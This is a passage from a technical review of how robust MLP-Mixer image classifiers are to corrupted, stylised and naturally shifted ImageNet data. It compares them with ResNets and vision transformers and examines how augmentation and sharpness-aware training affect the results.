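| Mixer-B/16 | 76.44 | 80.64 | 76.68 | 76.47 | 72.53 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 71.76 | 82.89 | 72.34 | 71.77 | 68.25 |

The ranking of the two model sizes is strong evidence that the three later measurements used Mixers trained on ImageNet alone, since it depends little on how each group prepared the images. When Tolstikhin and colleagues trained from scratch, the large Mixer overfitted and scored almost 5 points below the base model. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, it scored about 2 points above the base model. In all three later measurements, the large model scores below the base model.

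Google's files fit this reading. Google Research's *Vision Transformer* (2021), a demo notebook, lists the files Google has stored online. They include a folder of vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, but no such folder for Mixers. A comment in the code describes the 1,000-class Mixer only as trained on ImageNet. The project's description, Google Research's *Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer Architectures* (2020), lists Mixers trained on ImageNet and Mixers trained on ImageNet-21k, but mentions none that Google pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

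Even timm's source code is inconsistent. In *MLP-Mixer, ResMLP, and gMLP in PyTorch* (Wightman, 2021), the label mentions ImageNet-21k, while the description of each function reads "ImageNet-1k pretrained weights". Google's real ImageNet-21k Mixers are hard to confuse with the 1,000-class models, because they are separate files with 21,843 output classes. Hugging Face's *Model card for mixer_b16_224.goog_in21k* lists 75.9 million parameters for the base version, compared with 59.9 million for the 1,000-class model. The larger final classifier accounts for the difference.

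Benz and colleagues state that their Mixers were trained on ImageNet alone, and Morrison and colleagues took theirs from timm. Rahman and Lee used downloaded weights and list the model only as "MLPMixer", with a clean accuracy of 76.44%. That is exactly the published accuracy of Mixer-B/16 trained from scratch, so they may have copied the number instead of measuring it.

### Accuracy on ImageNet-C

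Benz and colleagues tested models on the 15 standard corruptions at all five severities. Their mean corruption error for ResNet-50 is 76.7, the same as Hendrycks and Dietterich's original figure, and their Mixers have the expected clean accuracy. Their ImageNet-C results are therefore the most reliable of those discussed here.

The last column of the table gives effective robustness, estimated from a line through the two ordinary ResNets on the logit scale. Two networks make a crude baseline, and the line must be extended well beyond them for models with more than 80% clean accuracy. The networks marked SWSL are ResNets pretrained on about a billion Instagram images with hashtags as labels.

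| Network | Extra training data | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Distance from ResNet line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | 69.8 | 32.9 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1 | 39.2 | 0 |
| Mixer-L/16 | none | 71.8 | 40.5 | +5.7 |
| Mixer-B/16 | none | 76.5 | 47.0 | +7.5 |
| ResNet-18 SWSL | Instagram | 73.3 | 37.8 | +1.6 |
| ResNet-50 SWSL | Instagram | 81.2 | 52.0 | +6.7 |
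| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 81.4 | 58.9 | +13.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 82.9 | 64.1 | +16.3 |

Mixer-B/16 and ResNet-50 have almost the same clean accuracy, but the Mixer is 7.8 points more accurate on corrupted images. Mixer-L/16 is more than 4 points less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but still slightly more accurate on corrupted ones. The usual expectation that a weaker prior reduces robustness therefore does not hold on this benchmark.

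Mixer-B/16's lead is partly due to the choice of ResNet-50 for comparison. The ResNet-50 in the table has the same clean accuracy as the PyTorch checkpoint, which in Taori and colleagues' collection is about 4 points behind the best comparable network on corruptions. If the same spread holds on the 15 standard corruptions, Mixer-B/16 leads the best comparable convolutional network by about 4 points, compared with 8 over ResNet-50. That gap is only slightly outside the ordinary scatter on ImageNet-C.

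The vision transformers are further above the line, but unlike the Mixers, they were trained on ImageNet-21k. Benz and colleagues also had a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone, whose 76.7% clean accuracy made it a close match for Mixer-B/16. They tested it against adversarial attacks (small changes to an image chosen to cause an error) but left it out of the corruption results. The data therefore do not show whether transformers are more robust to corruptions than Mixers when both are trained on the same images.

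Morrison and colleagues compared 20 networks, including four convolutional ones, on 19 corruptions, using only severities 2 and 5. They call their measure the mean corruption error, but they don't divide by AlexNet's errors. The printed formula subtracts one severity's error from the other's, while the text describes a sum. The reported values make sense only as plain average error rates, so 65.54 means that a network misclassified 65.54% of the corrupted images.

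| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Average error on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.02 | 65.54 |
| GoogLeNet | 71.70 | 68.82 |
| VGG-16 | 69.63 | 75.10 |
| AlexNet | 56.44 | 83.18 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 72.53 | 65.54 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 68.25 | 69.65 |
| DeiT-tiny | 71.92 | 60.08 |

Mixer-B/16 and ResNet-50 have the same error on corrupted images, which is the basis for the conclusion that Mixers resemble convolutional networks. But Mixer-B/16 is 3.5 points less accurate on clean images, so the comparison favours it after adjusting for clean accuracy. Mixer-B/16 is about 4 points above a line fitted on the logit scale to the four convolutional networks, and Mixer-L/16 is almost 5 points above it. GoogLeNet is 2 points above the same line and VGG-16 is 2 points below, so the Mixers' lead is again moderate. The tie between Mixer-B/16 and ResNet-50 could also be a copying error, since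 such different networks have errors that match to two decimal places.

The Mixers' clean scores in this study are 3.5 to 4 points below the published ones, which suggests a fault in the test. Two vision transformers from timm also score low. Morrison and colleagues report 75.7% for the base model and 79.2% for the large one, whereas Benz and colleagues report 81.4% and 82.9%. ResNet-50 and the DeiT transformers have roughly the expected accuracies.

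One possible cause is the scaling of pixel values. In Wightman's code, Google's Mixers use a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 for each colour channel, which maps pixels to values between −1 and 1. Many other networks use the average colour statistics of ImageNet. Applying the ImageNet scaling to all 20 networks would have harmed the results of the Mixers and Google's transformers but not the others.

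Replacing the Mixer's 72.53% with the published 76.44% would not fix the comparison. It would put Mixer-B/16 almost exactly on the convolutional line, but the error on corrupted images was measured with the same faulty setup and would probably also fall with correct inputs. Benz and colleagues, whose clean scores are correct, found that the Mixer had a clear lead over ResNet-50. Their result deserves more weight, and Morrison and colleagues' figures are at least compatible with it.

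The same fault weakens the comparison with DeiT-tiny, a small transformer from a family designed to train on ImageNet without larger datasets. DeiT-tiny has only 5 million parameters, yet its error rate on the corrupted images was 5.5 points lower than Mixer-B/16's, at almost the same measured clean accuracy. If the Mixer received badly scaled images, some of this gap is due to the scaling rather than to attention.

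### Fine detail, texture and adversarial patterns

Benz and colleagues filtered images before classification to examine which features a network relies on, since accuracy on ImageNet-C does not show this. A low-pass filter removes high spatial frequencies, which carry fine texture and sharp edges, and leaves a blurred picture. A high-pass filter keeps the fine detail and removes broad areas of light and colour.

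Under low-pass filtering, the ResNets' accuracy fell most sharply, and the Mixers' fell faster than the transformers' over the middle of the range. Under high-pass filtering, the transformers lost the most accuracy. Benz and colleagues conclude that, apart from differences in absolute accuracy, the Mixers' curves resemble those of convolutional networks more than those of transformers.

This result bears on whether a weak prior leads to different solutions. A Mixer can combine distant patches from its first layer, yet after training on ImageNet it depended on fine detail in roughly the way a ResNet does. A transformer-like preference for coarse structure therefore probably doesn't explain its better accuracy on ImageNet-C. The comparison with transformers is less certain, because the main transformers in the study were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which may have changed the frequencies they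 use.

Morrison and colleagues measured reliance on texture more directly with 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Shape bias was 37% for Mixer-B/16 and 39% for Mixer-L/16, against 26% for ResNet-50 and 16% for VGG-16. The two large-scale transformers from Google reached 49% and 55%. The Mixers relied on texture somewhat less than the convolutional networks did, but their answers still matched texture more often than shape.

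Among the models Morrison and colleagues tested, those with higher shape bias generally made fewer errors under corruption. The connection is loose, since the smallest Swin transformer (a design that applies attention within local windows) had a shape bias of only 25% but made far fewer such errors than either Mixer. They also cite earlier work in which Mummadi and others trained networks on stylised images and found that the images themselves, not the increase in shape bias, improved corruption robustness. Augmentation could likewise have raised both shape bias and corruption robustness in the Mixers.

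Adversarial attacks give a clearer sign that Mixers have weaknesses of their own. Benz and colleagues altered images to fool one network and tested them on others. Mixer-L/16 misclassified 89% of the images made to fool Mixer-B/16, while ViT-B/16 misclassified only 34% and ResNet-50 only 32%. ResNets were similarly vulnerable to images made to fool other ResNets. Networks of the same family therefore share more weaknesses than networks of different families, even when their accuracies are similar.

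Benz and colleagues also calculated universal perturbations, each a single faint pattern that can be added to any image. Both Mixers misclassified more than 95% of images with patterns made for other networks, while ResNet-50 misclassified 26% to 63% and ViT-B/16 12% to 42%. The Mixers' error rate hardly depended on which network the pattern came from, and Benz and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. A Mixer can thus tolerate ImageNet-C's noise and blur better than a ResNet and still misclassify almost every image after a different kind of small change.

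### ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

Rahman and Lee report the Mixer's results under natural shift and on a stylised version of ImageNet with severely distorted textures. The best comparison is with convolutional networks of similar clean accuracy. MnasNet, GhostNet, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet are all compact designs that use little computation.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | Stylised images (%) |
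|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MnasNet | 75.2 | 2.88 | 34.35 | 21.67 | 7.63 |
| GhostNet | 75.70 | 3.24 | 33.19 | 21.63 | 9.94 |
| MobileNetV3 | 75.77 | 4.59 | 35.11 | 22.95 | 10.85 |
| Mixer | 76.44 | 5.79 | 32.75 | 19.32 | 10.04 |
| EfficientNet | 77.10 | 7.07 | 37.05 | 25.07 | 11.45 |

The Mixer's clean accuracy is halfway between MobileNetV3's and EfficientNet's. If its accuracy on the shifted datasets were also halfway between theirs, it would score 5.8% on ImageNet-A, 36.1% on ImageNet-R and 24.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. It matches the ImageNet-A figure but is about 3 points short on ImageNet-R and almost 5 short on ImageNet-Sketch. Despite the higher shape bias that Morrison and colleagues measured, the Mixer also has no advantage on the stylised images.

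The deficit on ImageNet-Sketch is larger than it looks because accuracy there is low. On the logit scale, Mixer-B/16's deficit is about 0.28, nearly as large as its lead of about 0.30 over the ResNet line on ImageNet-C. This combination is unsurprising because Taori and colleagues found little relation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to natural shifts.

Rahman and Lee list 11 convolutional networks, including MobileNetV3, with clean accuracies between 74% and 77.5%. Nine of them outperform the Mixer on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so the compact networks are not an especially difficult comparison. NFResNet, a ResNet without normalisation layers, reaches 31.5% on ImageNet-Sketch with a clean accuracy of 75.9%. The two exceptions are VGG-19 and PNASNet, and both have doubtful clean scores. VGG-19's 76.3% is about 2 points higher than Taori and colleagues measured for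 a VGG-19, and Rahman and Lee give PNASNet's score as 74.2% in their results table but 75.9% in their text.

Other rows give stronger reasons to doubt the data. MobileViT, a small transformer with 78.4% clean accuracy, scores 0.57% on ImageNet-R and 0.11% on ImageNet-Sketch, which is about chance. BEiT, another transformer, falls from 82.9% to 2.05% on sketches. TResNet and TNT are unrelated designs but have identical scores on four shifted sets, so one row is probably a copy of the other. TinyNet's clean accuracy is 59.9%, yet it outperforms EfficientNet on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. EdgeNeXt, a hybrid network, scores 51% on ImageNet-R despite a clean accuracy of only 71.2%.

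These errors matter for the Mixer because its clean and shifted scores may come from different tests. If Rahman and Lee scaled the images wrongly for some networks, the Mixer's shifted accuracy would be too low, while the copied clean score of 76.44% would be unaffected. Incorrect scaling may also explain why Mixer-B/16's clean accuracy was about 4 points too low in Morrison and colleagues' study. An error of that size could produce much of the Mixer's apparent deficit.

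Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues measured 36.1% accuracy for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, 3.4 points higher than the Mixer's, which gives limited outside support to the result on that dataset. Rahman and Lee's own ResNet is of little help as a reference because they report 79.29% clean accuracy for it but only 28.93% on ImageNet-R, well below the standard ResNet-50.

The clean scores also cover all 1,000 classes, while ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each have only 200. This mismatch doesn't affect timm's own results, which are copied in OpenI's *Validation and Benchmark Results*. Networks with similar overall accuracy can differ on a subset of classes, so a gap of 2 or 3 points on ImageNet-R is uncertain even if every measurement is correct. The Mixer's larger deficit on ImageNet-Sketch is more credible because that dataset has all 1,000 classes.

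The agreement on ImageNet-A adds little evidence because the Mixer is near the bend. None of the three studies tested ImageNetV2, where a 2-point departure would mean the most.

### Augmentation as an alternative explanation

The Mixers and the standard ResNet-50 differ in training as well as design. *Supplementary Materials for MLP-Mixer*, by Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, lists the settings for training from scratch. Training lasted 300 epochs. RandAugment applied two random operations to each training image, such as a rotation, a shear or a change of colour or contrast. Mixup blended pairs of images and their labels, and stochastic depth skipped some layers at random. The team tried several strengths of each technique, including none, and chose fairly strong augmentation for both Mixers.

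Tolstikhin and colleagues note that convolutional networks were traditionally trained on ImageNet with a much simpler recipe, based on random crops. Benz and colleagues do not describe how they trained or obtained their ResNet-50, but its accuracy of 76.13% matches that of PyTorch's standard checkpoint, which was trained with only random crops and flips as augmentation. They acknowledge that with publicly available models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors" besides architecture.

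Augmentation alone can produce a gap as large as the Mixer's lead over ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, which is 7.8 points. In Taori and colleagues' results, AugMix raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on corruptions by 9 points and CutMix raised it by 3. RandAugment also changes brightness and contrast, two of the properties that ImageNet-C alters, so the Mixers, unlike the plain ResNet-50, were trained on milder versions of some test conditions.

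The confound is hard to avoid with released weights because a Mixer needs strong augmentation and regularisation more than a ResNet does. Tolstikhin and colleagues report that Mixers overfit without extra regularisation, so a Mixer trained with only crops and flips would probably have much lower clean accuracy. Strong augmentation partly makes up for the convolutional prior that a Mixer lacks, and the robustness that comes with it may be a side effect.

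Augmentation is a less natural explanation for the results on renditions and sketches, because the Mixer scored lower than the convolutional networks on both. One might expect strong augmentation to help the Mixer on ImageNet-R, as DeepAugment and AugMix helped ResNet-50, although the A1 recipe in Hesse and colleagues' survey had the opposite effect.

Rahman and Lee describe their comparison as a unified training setup, but they trained only some of the networks themselves, including EfficientNet. They downloaded the weights for the Mixer and most of the others. The networks that beat the Mixer on sketches may have been trained with weaker or equally strong augmentation, or for a different number of epochs. Training a Mixer and a convolutional network from scratch with the same recipe would remove this uncertainty.

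## Training ResNets, vision transformers and Mixers with one recipe

Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, came close to comparing Mixers and convolutional networks under a single training recipe. They trained six ResNets, six vision transformers and six Mixers from scratch on ImageNet, with only random crops and horizontal flips as augmentation. They trained each network once with an ordinary optimizer and once with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM).

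Some training settings differed between the three families. Chen and colleagues trained the ResNets for 90 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, after which further training brought almost no gain. They trained the transformers and Mixers for 300 epochs with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. They also tuned the strength of SAM separately for each network. The Mixers are therefore better matched with the transformers than with the ResNets.

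### Sharp minima and sharpness-aware minimization

Training adjusts the weights w to lower the loss L(w). A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, and flat if they barely raise it. Models at flat minima are often more accurate on new images, perhaps because a solution that depends on exact weights is more likely to have fitted accidents of the training set.

Chen and colleagues measured sharpness in two ways. The first is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue gives the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. The second is the average training loss after adding random noise to the weights.

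| Network | Largest curvature, ordinary training | Largest curvature, SAM | Training loss, ordinary training | Loss with noisy weights, ordinary training | Loss with noisy weights, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 179.8 | 42.0 | 0.86 | 2.39 | 2.16 |
| ViT-B/16 | 738.8 | 20.9 | 0.65 | 6.66 | 0.96 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 1644.4 | 22.5 | 0.45 | 7.78 | 1.01 |

With ordinary training, the Mixer had the lowest training loss of the three but the lowest clean accuracy, 66.4% against 74.6% for the transformer and 78.5% for the ResNet. It overfitted the most and converged to the sharpest minimum.

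Chen and colleagues suspected that the Mixer's freedom in combining patches was responsible. To test this, they removed a ViT-B/16's softmax, which turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. The training loss fell from 0.65 to 0.56, but clean accuracy also fell, from 74.6% to 70.5%, and the largest curvature rose to 1,236. Restricting how patches mix can thus act as a useful prior. In the Mixer, however, the largest curvature of the token-mixing MLPs was only 96, compared with 418 for the channel-mixing MLPs and 1,042 for the projection that turns patches into features.

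SAM minimises the worst loss within a small distance r of the current weights:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le r} L(w+\epsilon).$$

Finding the exact worst point would be too slow, so each update uses an approximation. The optimizer computes the gradient at w and moves a distance r in the direction that increases the loss most steeply, to the point w + r∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖. It computes a second gradient there and uses that gradient to update w. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training. The extra computation does not explain the gains, because doubling ordinary training to 600 epochs improved neither clean accuracy nor robustness.

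The best r was 0.02 for ResNet-152, 0.2 for ViT-B/16 and 0.6 for Mixer-B/16. SAM raised their clean accuracies by 0.8, 5.3 and 11.0 points respectively. Chen and colleagues conclude that networks with less inductive bias gain more from SAM. The gains differed even more with a tenth of the training images, where SAM raised Mixer-B/16 from 21.0% to 43.5% but ResNet-152 only from 54.6% to 57.1%. SAM seems to supply some of the constraint that convolution provides.

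Sharpness is not a complete explanation, though. Strong augmentation raised ViT-B/16's clean accuracy to 79.6%, almost as much as SAM did, but its largest curvature more than doubled to 1,659. The second measure, loss under noisy weights, did improve, falling to 1.23.

### Accuracy on clean and shifted images

The table gives accuracies in percent, with ordinary training before each arrow and SAM after it.

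| Network | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-S/32 | 63.9 → 66.7 | 49.5 → 52.4 | 15.9 → 18.6 | 35.2 → 39.3 |
| Mixer-S/16 | 68.8 → 72.9 | 54.8 → 58.9 | 15.9 → 20.1 | 35.6 → 42.0 |
| Mixer-S/8 | 70.2 → 75.9 | 56.1 → 62.3 | 15.4 → 20.5 | 34.6 → 42.4 |
| Mixer-B/32 | 62.5 → 72.4 | 47.6 → 58.0 | 14.6 → 22.8 | 33.8 → 46.2 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 66.4 → 77.4 | 50.8 → 63.9 | 14.5 → 24.7 | 33.8 → 48.8 |
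| Mixer-B/8 | 68.6 → 79.0 | 53.9 → 65.5 | 14.3 → 23.5 | 32.0 → 48.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 → 76.7 | 63.6 → 64.6 | 22.2 → 23.3 | 44.6 → 46.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.5 → 79.3 | 66.3 → 67.3 | 25.3 → 25.7 | 50.0 → 52.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6 → 79.9 | 61.3 → 67.5 | 20.1 → 26.4 | 46.6 → 56.5 |

S and B mean small and base, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. Chen and colleagues report the SAM results and the gains, so the values before the arrows are the SAM results minus the gains. In *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training*, Zhuang, Gong and colleagues (2022) used the same setup and report the results without SAM directly. For the ResNets and Mixers that appear in both papers, their values match the subtracted ones, except for Mixer-S/32 on ImageNet-R, where they report 16.9%.

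The ImageNet-C figures are average accuracies over 19 corruptions at five severities, so they aren't directly comparable with Benz and colleagues' averages over 15. Chen and colleagues don't say which version of ImageNetV2 they used, but ResNet-50's 12.4-point drop suggests it was MatchedFrequency.

With ordinary training, every Mixer was less accurate than ResNet-50 on all four test sets. With SAM, Mixer-B/16 was more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean, corrupted and rendition images but still slightly less accurate on ImageNetV2.

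Chen and colleagues also trained Mixer-B/16 with mixup and RandAugment, which Tolstikhin and colleagues used for the original Mixers. Clean accuracy was 76.5% with this augmentation and 78.1% with both augmentation and SAM. The paper and its appendices do not include these models' accuracy on shifted data, so the study cannot show directly how much of the released Mixers' advantage on ImageNet-C comes from augmentation.

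### Effective robustness relative to the ResNets

Chen and colleagues do not calculate effective robustness. The figures below are a new calculation from their published accuracies. The reference models are their own six ResNets, each with and without SAM, which gives 12 points with clean accuracies from 76.0% to 81.1%. A least-squares line through these points on the logit scale gives, for ImageNet-C,

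$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{shifted}) = -1.713 + 1.308\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{clean}).$$

Mixer-B/16 with SAM has a clean accuracy of 77.4%, whose logit is 1.231. The line predicts a shifted logit of 1.308 × 1.231 − 1.713 = −0.103, which corresponds to an accuracy of 47.4%. The actual accuracy is 48.8%, so the Mixer's effective robustness is +1.4 points. Lines fitted the same way have a slope of 1.00 and an intercept of −2.40 for ImageNet-R, and a slope of 0.86 and an intercept of −0.44 for ImageNetV2.

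| Network trained with SAM | ImageNet-C (points) | ImageNet-R (points) | ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-S/32 | +8.4 | +3.2 | −1.6 |
| Mixer-B/32 | +7.3 | +3.6 | −1.7 |
| Mixer-S/16 | +2.3 | +0.5 | −1.4 |
| Mixer-B/16 | +1.4 | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| Mixer-S/8 | −2.3 | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| Mixer-B/8 | −1.6 | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| ViT-S/32 | +10.2 | +3.6 | −0.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | +9.9 | +3.8 | −1.0 |
| ViT-S/16 | +4.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
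| ViT-B/16 | +4.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| ViT-S/14 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| ViT-S/8 | +0.4 | −2.9 | +0.8 |

How much these distances matter depends on the ResNets' own scatter around their line, which is at most 1.9 points on ImageNet-C, 1.3 points on ImageNet-R and 0.3 points on ImageNetV2. Mixers with 16-pixel patches are therefore barely distinguishable from ResNets on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Those with 32-pixel patches are clearly above both lines, and those with 8-pixel patches are slightly below them. Whether a Mixer is more or less robust than expected depends on its patch size and on the test set.

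The Mixers' ImageNetV2 deficits are small but consistent. Two of the Mixers, B/16 and B/8, lie within the ResNets' range of clean accuracy, so comparing them with the line requires no extrapolation. Mixer-B/8 has 79.0% clean accuracy and 65.5% on ImageNetV2, while ResNet-101 with SAM has 78.6% and 66.7%. The transformers, which had the same optimizer and number of epochs as the Mixers, are closer to the line at every matching model size and patch width.

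This deficit is slightly larger than the one point Miller and colleagues' conjecture allows, but it is weak evidence against the conjecture. All six Mixers were tested on the same 10,000 ImageNetV2 images and probably make similar mistakes, so their results are not six independent measurements.

On ImageNet-R, a departure of a point or two could also come from the mismatch in classes, because ImageNet-R covers only 200 ImageNet classes and Chen and colleagues report clean accuracy on all 1,000.

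Most of the other Mixers are less accurate on clean images than any of the ResNets, so predicting their robustness requires extending the line beyond the ResNets' range. At Mixer-S/32's clean accuracy of 66.7%, the ImageNet-C line has a statistical uncertainty of about ±4 points, assuming the relation stays linear. Mixer-S/32 is 8.4 points above the line, which exceeds this uncertainty, but smaller departures at such low clean accuracies are hard to interpret.

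Each result also comes from a single training run. Zhuang and colleagues state that the standard deviation between runs is typically below 0.1 points, but they give no figures for individual test sets. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports three runs of several convolutional networks, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points for clean accuracy, 0.1 for ImageNet-R, and 0.2 to 0.6 for the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C. If Mixers vary about as much, chance could explain differences of a few tenths of a point but not the effect of patch size.

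### Why patch size might matter

Comparing two Mixers with similar clean accuracy shows the patch-size effect without a fitted line. Trained with SAM, Mixer-B/32 has 72.4% clean accuracy and Mixer-S/16 has 72.9%, but Mixer-B/32 is more accurate by 4.2 points on ImageNet-C and 2.7 points on ImageNet-R. The two models also differ in size, but small and base models with the same patch size have similar effective robustness in the table above.

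Moving from Mixer-B/16 to Mixer-B/8, which uses smaller patches, raises accuracy by 1.6 points on clean images but only 0.1 on ImageNet-C, and lowers it by 1.2 points on ImageNet-R. The extra detail that helps on ordinary photographs does not seem to help when images are corrupted or drawn in a different style.

The Mixer's weaker prior may be part of the explanation. A base Mixer has 784 locations with 8-pixel patches and 49 with 32-pixel patches, so the smaller patches give each token-mixing MLP 16 times as many location-specific weights. The model then has more to learn about how locations relate and can overfit more easily. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the transformers show the same order on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and attention has no separate mixing weight for each pair of locations.

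The patches are a more likely cause, since both families use them. A 32-pixel patch contains 3,072 colour values, which the base models compress into 768 features. A 16-pixel patch contains only 768 values, so its projection can preserve all of them. Compression may force the network to discard fine detail, which noise and blur damage most. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* found a similar trade-off in convolutional networks, where larger input patches improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy.

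On ImageNetV2, by contrast, transformers with smaller patches have higher effective robustness. Its photographs are new but of ordinary quality, so fine detail is presumably as useful as on ImageNet. The Mixers are below the line by almost the same amount at every patch size.

### How the optimizer changes the result

SAM raised Mixer-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 15.0 points, from 33.8% to 48.8%. Chen and colleagues emphasise that this 44% relative improvement is much larger than the 17% relative improvement on clean images. The ResNet line predicts such a difference, with a gain of 16.9 points on ImageNet-C for a rise in clean accuracy from 66.4% to 77.4%.

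On corrupted images, the relative robustness of SAM is +15.0 points, but the Mixer's effective robustness fell from +3.3 to +1.4. The fall is not meaningful, because the uncertainty of the line at 66.4% clean accuracy is about 4 points. There is no sign that SAM made the Mixer more robust to corruption than a ResNet of the same clean accuracy. On the two natural shifts, effective robustness rose slightly, from −0.7 to +1.0 on ImageNet-R and from −2.9 to −1.2 on ImageNetV2.

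Zhuang and colleagues argue that SAM does not always prefer flat minima. The worst nearby loss equals the loss at w plus the gap between them, so a sharp minimum with a very low loss can score as well as a flatter one with a higher loss. Their method, GSAM, reduces this gap with a second step that moves the weights at right angles to SAM's gradient, in a direction that raises the loss at w but barely changes the worst nearby loss.

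GSAM raised Mixer-B/16's clean accuracy by only 0.4 points over SAM, to 77.8%, but raised its ImageNet-C accuracy by 5.6 points, to 54.4%. The table shows effective robustness on ImageNet-C for several networks, calculated with the same ResNet line as before.

| Network | Ordinary training (points) | SAM (points) | GSAM (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-B/32 | +7.8 | +7.3 | +11.3 |
| Mixer-B/16 | +3.3 | +1.4 | +6.2 |
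| Mixer-S/8 | −1.0 | −2.3 | +1.5 |
| ViT-S/16 | +4.4 | +4.3 | +1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | +4.1 | +4.2 | +1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

With SAM, ViT-B/16 is almost 3 points further above the line than Mixer-B/16, but with GSAM it is 5 points closer to the line than the Mixer, so the ranking of the two designs depends on the training method. By contrast, Mixers with larger patches have higher effective robustness under all three methods. GSAM reduced the Mixers' deficits on ImageNetV2 to between 0.5 and 1.1 points.

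These results make it harder to interpret the comparison of released checkpoints, in which Benz and colleagues found Mixer-B/16 almost 8 points ahead of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. When both networks are trained with SAM and without strong augmentation, the lead falls to 2.3 points, and the Mixer is 0.7 points more accurate on clean images. Augmentation could therefore account for most of the released Mixer's lead. But the Mixer leads by 6.8 points when both networks are trained with GSAM, again without strong augmentation. Its lead can therefore be large or almost zero, depending on the training recipe.

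In an appendix, Chen and colleagues combined SAM with adversarial training, which gave Mixer-B/16 and ResNet-101 similar accuracy on both clean and shifted images. The Mixer reached 73.9% on clean images and the ResNet reached 73.6%. The Mixer was 1.0 point behind on ImageNet-C, 0.5 behind on ImageNet-R and 0.2 behind on ImageNetV2.

### Other comparisons that include all-MLP networks

In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 architectures for 100 epochs each with crops, flips and random colour changes. Like Chen and colleagues, they trained the convolutional networks with stochastic gradient descent and the transformers and Mixers with AdamW. They conclude that convolutional networks are the most robust to corruptions and other natural changes, followed by transformers and then Mixers.

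| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C score | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 41.4 | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.7 | 30.0 | 3.9 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 62.6 | 26.6 | 2.7 |

This ranking does not adjust for clean accuracy, and the Mixer is almost 14 points behind ResNet-50 on clean images. Tang and colleagues define the ImageNet-C score as one minus the mean corruption error (mCE), but the values look like plain average accuracies. Under that definition, a ResNet-50 score of 41.4 would mean an mCE of 58.6, far better than the usual 76.7.

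If the scores are accuracies, they allow a rough estimate of effective robustness. MobileNetV3 scored 30.2 on ImageNet-C with 69.2% clean accuracy, and a line through it and ResNet-50 on logit axes predicts 22.5 for the Mixer, about 4 points below its actual score. A second MobileNetV3, trained with AdamW, falls almost exactly on the line, which supports the estimate, although two networks are still a weak baseline. The result is close to the +3.3 points for Chen and colleagues' Mixer-B/16 with ordinary training. The ranking from *RobustART* thus reflects the Mixer's low clean accuracy under a short, lightly augmented recipe more than a special weakness to corruption.

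Tang and colleagues also changed one training technique at a time. AugMix raised the Mixer's ImageNet-C score by 13.7 points, from 26.6 to 40.3, but ResNet-50's by only 2.9 points. Training on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images raised the Mixer's score to 38.4 and its clean accuracy to 68.3%. Measured against the same rough line, this training raised the Mixer's effective robustness from about +4 to about +9 points. The recipe again matters at least as much as the choice between a Mixer and a convolutional network, and the Mixer is particularly sensitive to it.

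On ImageNet-A, the Mixer scores higher than ResNet-50 despite much lower clean accuracy, which fits that test set's bias against ResNet-50s.

*CycleMLP* (2021) reports mean corruption errors on ImageNet-C of 76.7 for ResNet-50 and, for two more all-MLP designs, 66.0 for ResMLP-12 and 53.7 for CycleMLP-S. CycleMLP-S is a later design that mixes nearby locations instead of the whole image at once. ResMLP-12's clean accuracy is 76.6% according to *Global Filter Networks for Image Classification* (2021), so it appears considerably more robust than a ResNet-50 with almost the same clean accuracy. Its lead over ResNet-50 is largest on the three kinds of noise, at 22 to 25 points, and smallest on JPEG compression, at 1.5 points.

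However, ResNet-50's error matches Hendrycks and Dietterich's figure for a plainly trained network, whereas ResMLP was trained with strong augmentation. The comparison therefore has the same confound as those based on released Mixers. *CycleMLP* also gives an error of 78.8 for a network listed only as "MLP-Mixer". Benz and colleagues' accuracies imply roughly 67 for Mixer-B/16 and, for Mixer-L/16, slightly less than ResNet-50's 76.7. The 78.8 matches neither and may come from a different checkpoint or test setup.

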